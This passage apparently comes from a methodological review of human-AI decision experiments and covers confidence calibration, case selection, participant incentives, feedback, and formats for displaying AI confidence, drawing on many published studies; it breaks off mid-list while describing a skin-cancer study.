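Papantonis and Belle object that comparing explanations with confidence treats explanations only as signs of reliability, when their main purpose is to help people understand the model. They gave 112 people a version of the census task with the income threshold raised to $100,000. One group saw only the model's predictions, and a second also saw its confidence. A third saw both, plus how often the model was right when it made each of the two possible predictions. A fourth saw all of this and charts of feature weights.

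The charts did improve understanding. In a test at the end, 64% of the people who had seen them could pick out the attribute that mattered most to the model in a particular case, and nobody else could. They were also better at predicting the model's answer and at saying which change to a profile would reverse it. Part of this advantage may come from selection, since only people in the chart group had to pass a chart-reading test to take part.

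But although these people understood the model better, they were no better than the others at spotting its errors, and the charts did not make their final answers more accurate. Improved understanding is therefore not evidence of improved decisions. An explanation that fails to beat the confidence baseline may still be useful for other purposes, because the baseline applies only to the claim that an explanation helps people decide when to accept a prediction.

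*EUCA* (2021) found that users also want explanations to detect bias or to deal with a challenge to the AI's decision. Davis and colleagues propose measuring each use with its own task. To test an explanation meant for debugging, for example, researchers could show people a model's mistakes, ask what caused them, and check the answers against causes the researchers had already identified. Confidence would be a poor baseline here because it contains no information about causes. A better baseline would be whatever developers would otherwise work with, such as the input and the wrong prediction.

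Explanations can be valuable even when they lead to worse scores. A reader of Hullman's post imagines an AI that advises a student not to study physics because she would probably regret it. Its explanation is that the department mistreats women, which might lead some students to enrol in protest. An experiment that scored decisions by later regret would count the explanation as harmful, even though the student had good reason to want to know it. This is a strong argument for giving her the explanation, but it doesn't show that the explanation makes decisions more accurate.

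### Confident errors

Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in 20 of the predictions it makes with 95% confidence. The confidence value can't show which predictions are wrong, but an explanation sometimes can. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations revealed that an image classifier treated snow as a sign of a husky. Someone who saw that the explanation highlighted only the snow would have reason to doubt the prediction, however confident the model was.

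Explanations probably have the most to add when the AI is confident but wrong, so researchers should test them on such errors. A typical set of cases contains very few. In each of Bansal and colleagues' two sets of reviews, only one of the 25 most confident predictions was wrong. Those experiments can show whether explanations raised accuracy overall, but they provide almost no evidence about whether explanations help people catch confident errors. If an AI makes 40 of its 100 predictions with an average confidence of 95%, about two of those 40 will be wrong, and catching both would raise overall accuracy by only two percentage points.

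Researchers can include additional high-confidence predictions that are wrong and report the results for them separately. They also need plenty of correct high-confidence predictions. Otherwise, an explanation that made people doubt everything would seem excellent at exposing errors.

Researchers should also check the dataset's answers. In a small follow-up, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues showed 43 people only predictions that the dataset marked as wrong, and warned them that the AI had probably made a mistake. Some participants said that the highlights had led them to the relevant part of the contract, even though the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. One of the researchers reviewed 29 of these cases and decided that the dataset's answer was wrong in 11. When a good model seems to have made an error, the dataset's answer is sometimes wrong, and scoring people against it would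 penalise them for rightly accepting the model's prediction.

### Poor confidence displays

*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) notes that showing a model's uncertainty makes people aware of when the model is more or less sure only if the estimates are reliable. Unreliable confidence values therefore make a weak baseline, which an explanation could beat without being very useful itself.

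Developers can often correct poor calibration. Bansal and colleagues adjusted their review classifier's poorly calibrated confidence values before showing them to participants. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues also adjusted their contract model's confidence, but found no correlation between the adjusted values and whether its predictions were correct. Their confidence baseline was therefore probably little better than showing the prediction alone, and might have been worse if people trusted the values.

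Before an experiment, researchers should check both the calibration and the discrimination of the confidence values, preferably on the cases that participants will see. If the values don't separate correct predictions from incorrect ones, the experiment can show whether explanations help people use that system, but not that they add anything to a good confidence display.

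## Choosing the cases and the accuracy of the AI

Suppose the company in the three-screen example repeats its test with an AI that is right on 95 of the 100 cases instead of 80, and that people accept the same percentages of its correct and incorrect predictions as before.

| What people see | Correct predictions accepted | Incorrect predictions accepted | Score with the 80% AI | Score with the 95% AI |
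|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 90% | 60% | 80 | 87.5 |
| Prediction and explanation | 97.5% | 85% | 81 | 93.4 |
| Prediction and confidence | 92.5% | 45% | 85 | 90.6 |
| (AI alone) | | | 80 | 95 |

Explanations now look best, although the people who see them are the worst at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. They gain 4.75 points over people who see confidence by accepting more correct predictions, and lose only 2 points by accepting more incorrect ones, because the AI makes few errors. At these acceptance rates, explanations do better than confidence when the AI is right more than about 89% of the time.

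The AI alone scores higher than all three groups. If the company has such an AI and a person must make the final decision, the explanations lead to better decisions. But requiring the person to accept every prediction would also improve decisions, with a score of 95, so the higher score with explanations is not evidence that they helped anyone judge whether a prediction was correct.

### Early experiments with a much better AI

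The hotel-review experiment in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) had this problem. In each condition, 80 crowd workers judged 20 reviews each. Showing the AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 51% to 61.9%. Their accuracy rose to 72.5% when the screen also highlighted the words that mattered most to the model, and to 74.6% when it instead stated that the AI was about 87% accurate.

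People who saw the prediction and the highlights gave the same answer as the AI on 78.7% of reviews. Given their accuracy and the AI's, this implies that they accepted about 79% of its correct predictions and 74% of its incorrect ones. They could barely distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones, yet their accuracy was more than ten percentage points higher than that of people who saw only the prediction.

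Lai and Tan also told some participants, falsely, that the AI was right only 50% of the time. These participants should have ignored the AI, but they accepted more of its predictions than people who saw no accuracy figure, and were significantly more accurate as a result.

Bansal and colleagues compiled eight earlier results on explanations, seven of them with figures, and found that the AI alone did best in all eight.

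| Task | Measure | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews (Lai and Tan) | Accuracy | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Deceptive reviews (later study) | Accuracy | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Income | Accuracy | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Nutrition | Accuracy | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Risk of low blood oxygen | Area under the curve | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Loan defaults | Rescaled error score | 0 | 1 | 0.68 |
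| House prices | Average error | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

The area under the curve is the chance that a case with the outcome gets a higher risk score than a case without it. On the loan score, people alone are at 0 and the AI alone is at 1. The 74.6% in the first row comes from the group that saw the AI's stated accuracy, not from a group that saw explanations, but the pattern would be the same with 72.5%.

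### Errors on the same cases

As the income experiment suggests, similar accuracy isn't enough if the person and the AI fail on the same cases.

Suppose a person and an AI are each right on 80 of 100 cases. If they fail on the same 20, a person who always picked the better of the two answers would still score 80, so no display could raise her score by helping her choose. If their errors are independent, both fail on about 4 cases, and perfect choices would score about 96. If they have no errors in common, perfect choices would score 100.

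Hemmer and colleagues tested this with 144 people and 15 distorted pictures. They built two AIs that each got 4 of the 15 wrong, and trained the second to do well on pictures that people find hard. People working alone were wrong about 30% of the time. They correctly identified about a quarter of the pictures that the first AI got wrong, and 93% of those that the second got wrong. With the first AI's help, their error rate was 24.7%, barely better than the AI's 26.7%. With the second, it was 14.6%. The researchers picked the pictures to produce this contrast, so the gap is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use.

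The most useful figure to report is therefore the share of cases that the AI gets wrong and people get right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ et al., 2026) found that, on tasks related to AI safety, groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and the AI 65.3%. The people were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of items, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) used an AI that was 19 points more accurate than people (68.9% against 49.9%), and the share was lower, at 8.9%. A more accurate AI leaves fewer errors for people to correct, but the less accurate partner can still help if the two make different errors.

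In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) derive a maximum correlation between human and AI errors, above which no rule for combining answers and confidence can beat the better partner. The simple version of their formula applies only when both partners are equally accurate and close to guessing. They also write that the limit gets stricter as accuracy rises, but that formula makes it looser, so experimenters are better off measuring the overlap in errors directly.

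### Selecting the cases

An experimenter can select cases in four steps:

1. Ask people like the intended participants to answer a large pool of cases without the AI. In pilots by Bansal and colleagues, people were right on 87% of beer reviews, 85% of book reviews and 67% of law-school questions.
2. Run the AI on the same pool and choose a set on which its accuracy is close to theirs. Bansal and colleagues chose reviews on which the AI scored 84% and law-school questions on which it scored 65%.
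3. Plot the share of people who got each case right, with the AI's errors in a different colour. If people also failed on most of those errors, choose other cases or another task.
4. Count the AI's errors, and count its high-confidence errors separately.

The main experiment still needs a group without the AI, because people's unaided accuracy can change after the pilot. On beer reviews, it fell from 87% in the pilot to 82% in the main experiment.

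The plot needs numbers beside it. Bansal and colleagues write in one place that most people were right about the book reviews the AI got wrong, and in another that the AI's errors on book reviews overlapped strongly with people's. Reporting people's accuracy separately on the AI's correct and incorrect predictions would have shown which was true.

An AI that is right on 84% of 50 reviews makes eight errors. A hundred participants then make 800 decisions about incorrect predictions, but these all concern the same eight reviews, so one oddly worded review could noticeably change the measured overreliance. Fixing this requires more cases rather than more participants.

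Adding confident errors can also make the displayed confidence too high for the cases shown. If 5 of the 20 predictions shown at 95% confidence are wrong, the AI is right on only 75% of them, and participants may learn to distrust a display that would be accurate in use. It is better to collect, say, 40 confident errors and show each participant only one, along with 19 correct predictions at the same confidence. Every participant then sees a calibrated AI, and the experiment still covers 40 different errors.

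Zhang and colleagues sampled evenly across five confidence bands to include more cases where the model was uncertain. A calibrated model would be right on about 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% of the cases in the five bands, so its accuracy on this sample would be about 75%. Suppose that in real use the bands contain 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 40% of cases, which gives an accuracy of 84%, and that a display raises people's accuracy by four percentage points in the two lowest bands and has no effect elsewhere. The even sample would show a gain of 1.6 points, while the gain in real use would be 0.6. Researchers can correct for this by weighting each band by its share of real cases, but the weighting can't remove the effect of participants getting used to an AI that is wrong a quarter of the time.

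The accuracy stated in the instructions should also match the AI's accuracy on the chosen cases. Cohen and colleagues told participants that the AI had a historical accuracy of about 76%, then gave them questions on which it was right 60% of the time. Participants who believed the 76% figure would have accepted too many of the AI's answers because of the instructions rather than the display.

Bansal and colleagues kept only unambiguous reviews, since nobody can score a decision fairly if the right answer is unclear. This made the task easier than the real one, where the unclear cases may be the ones that need a person. Shi and colleagues required the dataset's answers to be at least 90% accurate and the AI to score below 70% in screening. They looked at more than forty existing test sets and kept eight, often rejecting a set because the AI was close to perfect on it. Their results are therefore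 about tasks that are still hard for AI.

Suppose 10% of the answers in a yes-or-no dataset are wrong, and the AI is right 95% of the time. If the AI's mistakes are independent of the dataset's, the two will disagree on 14% of cases. A study that used the dataset as its answer key would count all of these as AI errors, even though the dataset would be wrong in about two-thirds of them.

### Paying people to think

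Participants who earn the same whatever they answer have little reason to check the AI. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers with crowd workers. Of the 88 that described pay, 47 reported both a base payment and a bonus. Researchers seldom explained how they had chosen the amounts.

Paying for accuracy doesn't remove the temptation to accept everything. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider a person who can accept a prediction or do the work of solving the case herself. She earns $\gamma$ for a right answer, loses $\beta$ for a wrong one, and values the effort of solving at $\lambda$. If the AI is right with probability $P_{AI}$ and she would be right with probability $P_H$, she does best for herself by accepting whenever

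$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}.$$

With a gain of 5 cents, a loss of 2 cents and effort worth 1 cent, the last term is 1/7, or about 0.14. Someone who would be right 80% of the time should therefore accept any prediction with at least 66% confidence. When she accepts one below 80%, she is overrelying on the AI even though she understands its confidence. Higher stakes reduce this problem. Making people answer before they see the prediction also reduces it, because they have already done the work.

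For the review task, Bansal and colleagues paid participants 5 cents for each correct answer, plus 50 cents if they scored above 90% or a dollar if they scored above 95%. Participants who accepted every AI answer would score 84% and earn no bonus. One weakness is that a participant who makes five mistakes in 50 reviews can no longer earn a bonus and may stop trying. On the law-school questions, the bonuses started at 30% and 50% accuracy, so participants could earn extra money by accepting every AI answer, which would give them a score of 65%.

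Holstein and colleagues tested a bonus for classifying pictures correctly without the AI's help. Their 180 participants classified 30 distorted pictures. People were stronger on ten of these, the AI was stronger on another ten, and they were about equal on the rest. The bonus reduced overreliance and improved accuracy when it applied only to pictures on which the AI had low confidence. When it applied to every picture, some participants pursued the bonus and were less accurate as a result.

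However, the targeted bonus would ruin a comparison with bare predictions, because participants could tell that the AI was unsure whenever the bonus was offered, even if the screen didn't show its confidence. Experiments on confidence displays should use the same pay rule in every group, and the rule shouldn't depend on the AI's confidence.

### Feedback after each case

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who learned the outcome after each conversation adjusted their reliance on an assistant based on how helpful it had been. Without this feedback, participants still found unhelpful assistants highly persuasive at the end of the experiment. Experimenters who want participants to know how good the AI is therefore need to tell them or show them the outcomes.

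Feedback may also teach people when to follow the AI. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers gave feedback after every picture and found that people came close to the best score possible with perfect choices. They credit this to the feedback, people's familiarity with everyday objects, and having people rate their own confidence. No group went without feedback, so its contribution is unknown.

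Feedback could hide the value of a confidence display, because people who see only predictions may learn which kinds of case the AI gets wrong and so need the display less. It could also exaggerate that value, because people who see confidence may learn that it is accurate and so use it more. Feedback also makes the order of cases matter. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, everyone saw the reviews in the same order, and one participant stopped taking the AI's advice after getting two answers wrong. Giving each participant a different random order prevents one unlucky start from affecting a whole group.

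Many real decision-makers get no such feedback. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have reoffended if released. In studies of jobs like this, a reasonable compromise is to give feedback during practice and withhold it during the scored cases.

### Crowd workers and experts

Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, and about a third simulated the AI instead of building one. Crowd workers are cheap enough to fill several groups of 100, but they can only do tasks that need little training. Screening narrows the sample further. Only 35% of the 508 people whom Bansal and colleagues recruited for the law-school questions passed the screening and finished, so the results describe only those people.

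Testing experts instead of crowd workers could change the result in either direction. Experts may know things the model doesn't, which would let them catch more of its errors. They may also be so accurate already that no display can help, a risk that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists as a cause of misleading null results. Even a small pilot with experts can show which is more likely, because it measures how often they are right when the AI is wrong. For a tool meant for radiologists, crowd workers' answers can't provide that figure.

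## Producing a confidence value that matches the error rate

A confidence baseline needs values that match how often the model is right. To produce them, developers compare the model's probabilities for its predictions with the actual results, correct any mismatch, and check the corrected values on the cases that participants will judge.

### Measuring the mismatch

The comparison requires held-out cases, which have known answers but played no part in training the model. Developers sort the model's predictions on these cases into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with larger bins counting for more. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, write it as

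$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $n$ is the number of cases, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf are that bin's accuracy and average confidence.

Suppose a model makes 50 predictions at 90% confidence, of which 40 are correct, and 50 at 60%, of which 30 are correct. The gap is 0.10 in the 90% bin and zero in the 60% bin, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. The ECE would also be 0.05 if all 50 predictions at 90% were correct, although the model would then be underconfident rather than overconfident. Researchers should therefore look at the individual bins as well as the ECE.

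### Correcting the values

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, *t*, before the softmax or sigmoid function turns the logits into probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.67. With *t* = 2 they become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls to 0.51. The model still predicts the same class, so its accuracy doesn't change. Developers choose the *t* that gives the correct answers to the held-out cases the highest probability overall.

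If the 100 predictions above come from a yes-or-no task, the best *t* is about 1.5. It turns 90% into 81% and 60% into 57%, and cuts the ECE from 0.05 to 0.02. Some error remains because the same *t* also lowers the 60% values, which were already right.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each confidence value with the accuracy observed at that value, and merges neighbouring values where necessary so that a higher original confidence never receives a lower corrected one. Here it would change 90% to 80% and leave 60% unchanged, giving an ECE of zero on these cases. But a model that is right 85% of the time in the long run could easily get only 40 out of 50 cases right, so part of the correction may reflect chance. Developers should fit the correction on some held-out cases and measure the ECE on others.

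Nizri and colleagues compared correction methods on a model that forecast rain and another that predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, with almost no change in accuracy.

The last check, on the study's own cases, is necessary because researchers rarely choose those cases at random. It is also noisy. With five bins of ten cases each, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.10 on average by chance. Researchers can avoid this by choosing cases so that, for example, nine of the ten predictions shown at 90% are correct.

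### Calibration without discrimination

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. Suppose three models each make 100 yes-or-no predictions and get 70 right. The first gives every prediction 70% confidence. The second gives 90% to 50 predictions, of which 45 are correct, and 50% to the rest, of which 25 are correct. The third makes the same predictions as the second but displays 99% and 80% instead of 90% and 50%.

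The user would be right on 65% of any group of cases working alone, so she accepts predictions with confidence above 65% and otherwise uses her own answer.

| Confidence displayed | ECE | Area under the curve | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every case | 0 | 0.50 | 70 |
| 90% or 50% | 0 | 0.74 | 77.5 |
| 99% or 80% | 0.195 | 0.74 | 70 |

The area under the curve here measures discrimination, as the chance that a correct prediction has higher confidence than an incorrect one, counting ties as half. The model that always displays 70% is perfectly calibrated, but this doesn't help the person, because she accepts every prediction. She also accepts every prediction from the 99%-or-80% model, which discriminates well but displays inflated values. Isotonic regression could correct those values, but no correction of this kind can help the 70% model, because that model gives every prediction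 the same confidence.

### Experiments with misleading confidence

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered, saw a simulated AI's answer with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people in a pilot had solved about a quarter. Seeing the AI's advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence was calibrated and by 2 points when it was miscalibrated.

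However, the researchers applied "calibrated" to single answers, meaning a correct answer with high confidence or an incorrect one with low confidence. Eight puzzles were calibrated in this sense, seven had the reverse, and five had medium confidence. Confidence therefore separated correct answers from incorrect ones perfectly on the eight puzzles and was always misleading on the seven, so the difference between 20 points and 2 reflects discrimination as well as calibration.

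The puzzles may also have contributed. The calibrated and miscalibrated sets contained different puzzles, and the paper doesn't report how many of the AI's answers were correct in each. People who can solve only a quarter of the puzzles gain mainly from correct advice, so a set with more correct advice would produce a larger gain regardless of the confidence labels. Fregosi and colleagues avoid this problem when they analyse correct and incorrect advice separately. People were more likely to give up a correct answer when the AI's wrong advice came with high confidence, and much more likely to keep a wrong answer when its correct advice came with low confidence.

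Tejeda Lemus and colleagues couldn't tell whether poor confidence values or poor predictions had harmed the users of their worst classifier. Separating the two effects requires comparing AIs that are equally accurate but display different confidence. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments, each with 126 people. Participants identified which of three American cities a photo showed, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

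In the first experiment, participants received no feedback or information about the AI's calibration. Only about a quarter of those with an overconfident or underconfident AI noticed the problem. In the second, the researchers told participants whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on ten practice photos. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI noticed the problem. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer and how many percentage points of accuracy they gained from its advice.

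| AI's average confidence | Switching, not told | Gain, not told | Switching, told | Gain, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 | 45% | 7.0 |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57% | 11.9 | 59% | 12.5 |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 | 46% | 8.0 |

Both kinds of miscalibration lowered people's accuracy by around five points, and telling them about it did not significantly help. People who knew their AI was overconfident accepted fewer of its wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. They switched to its answers even less often than people with the well-calibrated AI did. They also trusted its predictions less, although it was just as accurate.

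The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Anyone who corrected for a 20-point gap would have rejected too many answers. This can't explain the underconfident group, though. Their warning also described a 20-point gap, which should have encouraged them to accept more answers, but their switching barely rose.

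Li and colleagues matched only the AI's average confidence to its accuracy, which is a looser standard than calibration at every confidence level. They also had no group that saw predictions without confidence values, so the experiments don't show whether miscalibrated confidence is worse than none.

With more feedback, people can learn to correct for miscalibration. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI had correctly picked the more common colour in a display of moving dots. The colours were equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. They tested four sets of confidence values that separated correct answers from incorrect ones equally well. One set was centred on 50%, one was shifted up, one shifted down, and one reversed so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

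Participants learned the result after each of 50 trials. In the last ten, they judged 86% to 88% of the AI's answers correctly with the first three sets. With the reversed set they judged 69% correctly, and 44% of participants had not learned the pattern. A person who sees only confidence values of 99% and 80% could presumably also learn to doubt the 80% predictions. But this task was unusually easy to learn, since someone who used the confidence values perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. Participants also had no answer of their own to weigh against the AI's.

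### Trust after confident errors

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used bets to measure how trust changes over time. In each of 60 rounds, participants saw an invented question, an AI's answer and its confidence. They judged whether the answer was correct, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and learned the result. After ten ordinary rounds, one group saw the AI give five wrong answers in a row at 70% to 100% confidence.

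The group that saw confident errors bet an average of 5 cents and judged 78% of answers correctly, while a group that saw only ordinary rounds bet 7 cents and judged 89% correctly. The first group's bets were still lower at the end, 45 ordinary rounds later. After the errors, its participants earned about 4.0 cents per round, compared with 5.2 in the other group. Five correct answers with very low confidence reduced earnings slightly less, to 4.2 cents. In another version, confident errors on maths questions also lowered bets on trivia questions, and vice versa.

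In the ordinary rounds, however, every answer with more than 55% confidence was correct, so participants could learn a rule that never failed until the five errors. A calibrated AI would make occasional confident errors from the start, but it would get five answers in a row wrong at 85% confidence less than once in 10,000 attempts. The experiment therefore shows more about how people react to a sudden breakdown than about how they react to ordinary confident errors. When Dhuliawala and colleagues included only one confident error, they found no significant drop in later bets.

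### Whether calibration is the right target

People may not respond accurately to calibrated confidence, because they tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. By the formula that Nizri and colleagues used, people react to 90% as if it were 79%, so the researchers tested a display that made calibrated probabilities more extreme to compensate. Participants rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity because of a rain forecast, or to approve a loan.

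Their ratings followed the exaggerated probabilities more closely than the calibrated ones, but closer agreement with the displayed probabilities doesn't mean better decisions. Calibration alone made almost no difference, and it was unlikely to, because isotonic regression keeps the predictions in nearly the same order.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, did measure accuracy. They built a statistical model of how people had responded to earlier advice and used it to find the confidence values that should produce the most accurate final answers. If $A$ is the logit of the AI's original confidence in its prediction, the displayed confidence is

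$$g(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha A+\beta)}}$$

Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1, for example, changes 55% to 77% and 90% to 96%. The researchers tested their skewed values on four tasks, with 50 people each, and accuracy improved on nearly all. When they repeated two of the tasks in Britain, people who saw the skewed values gained 5.2 percentage points more from the advice than people who saw the original values.

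However, the advice was right 78% to 90% of the time, while people working alone were right only 64% to 73% of the time, so much of the gain may have come from people accepting more of the advice, as in Lai and Tan's experiment. In the researchers' simulation, skewing the advice added 3.1 points when it was 85% accurate, but only 0.7 points when it was 75% accurate. Participants also got no feedback that might have revealed the exaggeration. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead people and say that it is not ready for practical use. It would also make a poor baseline for explanations, because it mixes information about the AI's accuracy with persuasion.

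Calibrating the model can also be insufficient when a person and the model rely on the same evidence. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) study software that combines a person's answer with a model's confidence. Suppose the model gives "yes" 80% confidence, and a person who is right 80% of the time also answers "yes". If their errors are independent, their individual odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1, or a 94% chance that "yes" is correct. If they agree only because they noticed the same features of a picture, 94% is too high, and a less confident model would partly compensate.

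In a test with about 29,000 human classifications of pictures, a formula combined the human and model predictions, and the best-calibrated model never produced the best combined predictions. It did in a separate simulation, where the simulated person used only information that the model lacked, such as a patient's age and sex. People reading a screen don't apply this formula, so these results are only indirect evidence about confidence displays.

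*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that a different problem can arise when the person and the AI have separate information. In an invented example, an AI estimates the chance that each of 500 patients has a disease, and a doctor forms her own opinion by talking to them.

| AI's estimate | Sick, if doctor doubts disease | Sick, if doctor suspects disease | Sick, all patients |
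|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 of 200 (20%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| 60% | 36 of 40 (90%) | 24 of 60 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

The AI is perfectly calibrated across all patients. But when the doctor suspects disease, she should diagnose it if the AI's estimate is 40% and not if it is 60%. She is unlikely to discover this rule, because a higher estimate would naturally make her more willing to diagnose. If she responds that way, she can make at most 340 correct diagnoses, compared with 352 if she follows the rule.

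The proposed solution is to ask for the doctor's opinion first, then calibrate the AI separately for patients she suspects are sick and patients she doubts are sick. For patients she suspects are sick, the screen would then show 60% where it had shown 40%, and 40% where it had shown 60%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call confidence values human-aligned if they avoid such reversals. In data from the four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used, people with advice did better than the AI alone only on the task with the fewest reversals. This is weak evidence because the tasks differed in many other ways.

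The same researchers tested the idea with 703 people in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They could then change their guess after seeing a calibrated AI's estimate. By choosing which cards people saw, the researchers controlled how well people's confidence aligned with the AI's. Among people whose first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups changed to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. But the groups also saw different cards, which could explain some of the difference.

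Developers can usually change only the AI's confidence values. When Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez realigned these values using data from 302 of the participants, people made the best final guess only about two percentage points more often. That gain is small for so much extra data, so ordinary calibration is the more practical target for a confidence baseline.

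## Choosing the format and the moment of display

An experimenter with good confidence values still has to decide how to display them on screen, and whether to show them before or after the person gives their own answer.

Suppose a model classifies a photo of a dark patch of skin as one of seven diagnoses. It assigns 62% to a mole, 25% to melanoma and 9% to benign keratosis (a harmless growth). The other four diagnoses, two of them malignant, get 1% each.

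| Format | What the person sees | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Mole, 62% | Which other diagnoses are likely |
| Frequency | Mole; the AI is correct about 6 times out of 10 on similar cases | The other diagnoses, and what "similar" means |
| Label | Mole, low confidence | Whether "low" means 62% or 35% |
| Colour scale | "Mole" in mid-green, "melanoma" in pale green | The exact values |
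| Probabilities for every class | All seven diagnoses with their percentages | Nothing the model computed about them, but there is more to read |
| Prediction set | Mole, melanoma or benign keratosis | Which of the three is most likely |

In a yes-or-no task the choice matters less, because a percentage for one answer also gives the percentage for the other.

### Percentages, frequencies, labels and colours

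People can compare a percentage directly with how sure they are of their own answer, but they may not know what the percentage means. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence significantly improved performance, yet one participant "wasn't sure if I should trust the confidence level".

Confidence can also be stated as a frequency, which gives the same number as a percentage but explains it as how often the model is right in similar cases. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy used this wording in the census task, but no participants saw a percentage, so the experiment can't show which wording works better. The phrase "similar cases" can also mislead, because many people would take it to mean patches that look like the current one, when it usually means cases on which the model was equally confident.

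*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to translate confidence into concepts people already understand, such as categories, and to show numbers where people expect statistics. Labels are quick to read, but they discard information. If "high" starts at 80%, predictions at 81% and 99% get the same label, while those at 79% and 81% get different ones. Someone who is 85% sure of a different answer should reject the 81% prediction and probably accept the one at 99%, but she can't tell them apart by the label. The same guidance suggests hiding results when confidence is low. That may suit an app, but in an experiment it would remove the cases where a confidence display is most useful.

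A colour scale, like the shades of green that Tejeda Lemus and colleagues used, shows at a glance whether the model's confidence is concentrated on one answer or spread over several, but people can't read exact values from it.

### Accuracy on similar individuals

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared showing the model's confidence with showing a more literal frequency, how often the model was right about similar people. They asked 272 participants to predict whether Californians earned more than $80,000. To find where the model tended to fail, they trained a decision tree, a flowchart of questions about a person's attributes, on its mistakes. Californians who reached the same end point counted as similar. The model was right on 32 of the 40 scored cases.

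| What people saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, after learning that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar individuals | 81.5% |

The researchers tested these scores only against the group without AI, which joined separately from the others, and found that the last two groups scored significantly higher. It is more useful to compare confidence with the prediction alone. That gap is 3.5 points, about twice the standard error implied by the published figures, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The one-point gap between the last two groups could easily be chance.

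The researchers compared how often people accepted predictions. They chose the AI's errors so that the displayed confidence was misleadingly high (above 80%) on half of them and suitably low on the rest. The table shows the odds of acceptance as a multiple of the odds among people who saw only the prediction.

| Prediction | With confidence | With accuracy on similar individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.1 | 2.2 |
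| Wrong, high value displayed | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Wrong, low value displayed | 0.6 | 0.55 |

Both displays led people to accept more predictions with high values, including wrong ones, and to reject more of the errors with low values. Behzad and colleagues suggest that seeing accuracy on similar individuals helped people judge the AI slightly better, but the two displays did not differ significantly on the AI's errors. The experiment can't show which value better predicts the model's errors, because the researchers picked cases where both values were on the same side of 80%. The group shown accuracy on similar individuals also had a reference point that the confidence group lacked, since only they saw the AI's overall accuracy beside every prediction. Confidence is the simpler baseline because it requires no second model.

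### Probabilities for every class

The seven diagnoses in the example come from Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*. Their 302 participants, more than half of them dermatologists, diagnosed each image without help and then again with one of four kinds of support:

- the AI's probability for every diagnosis
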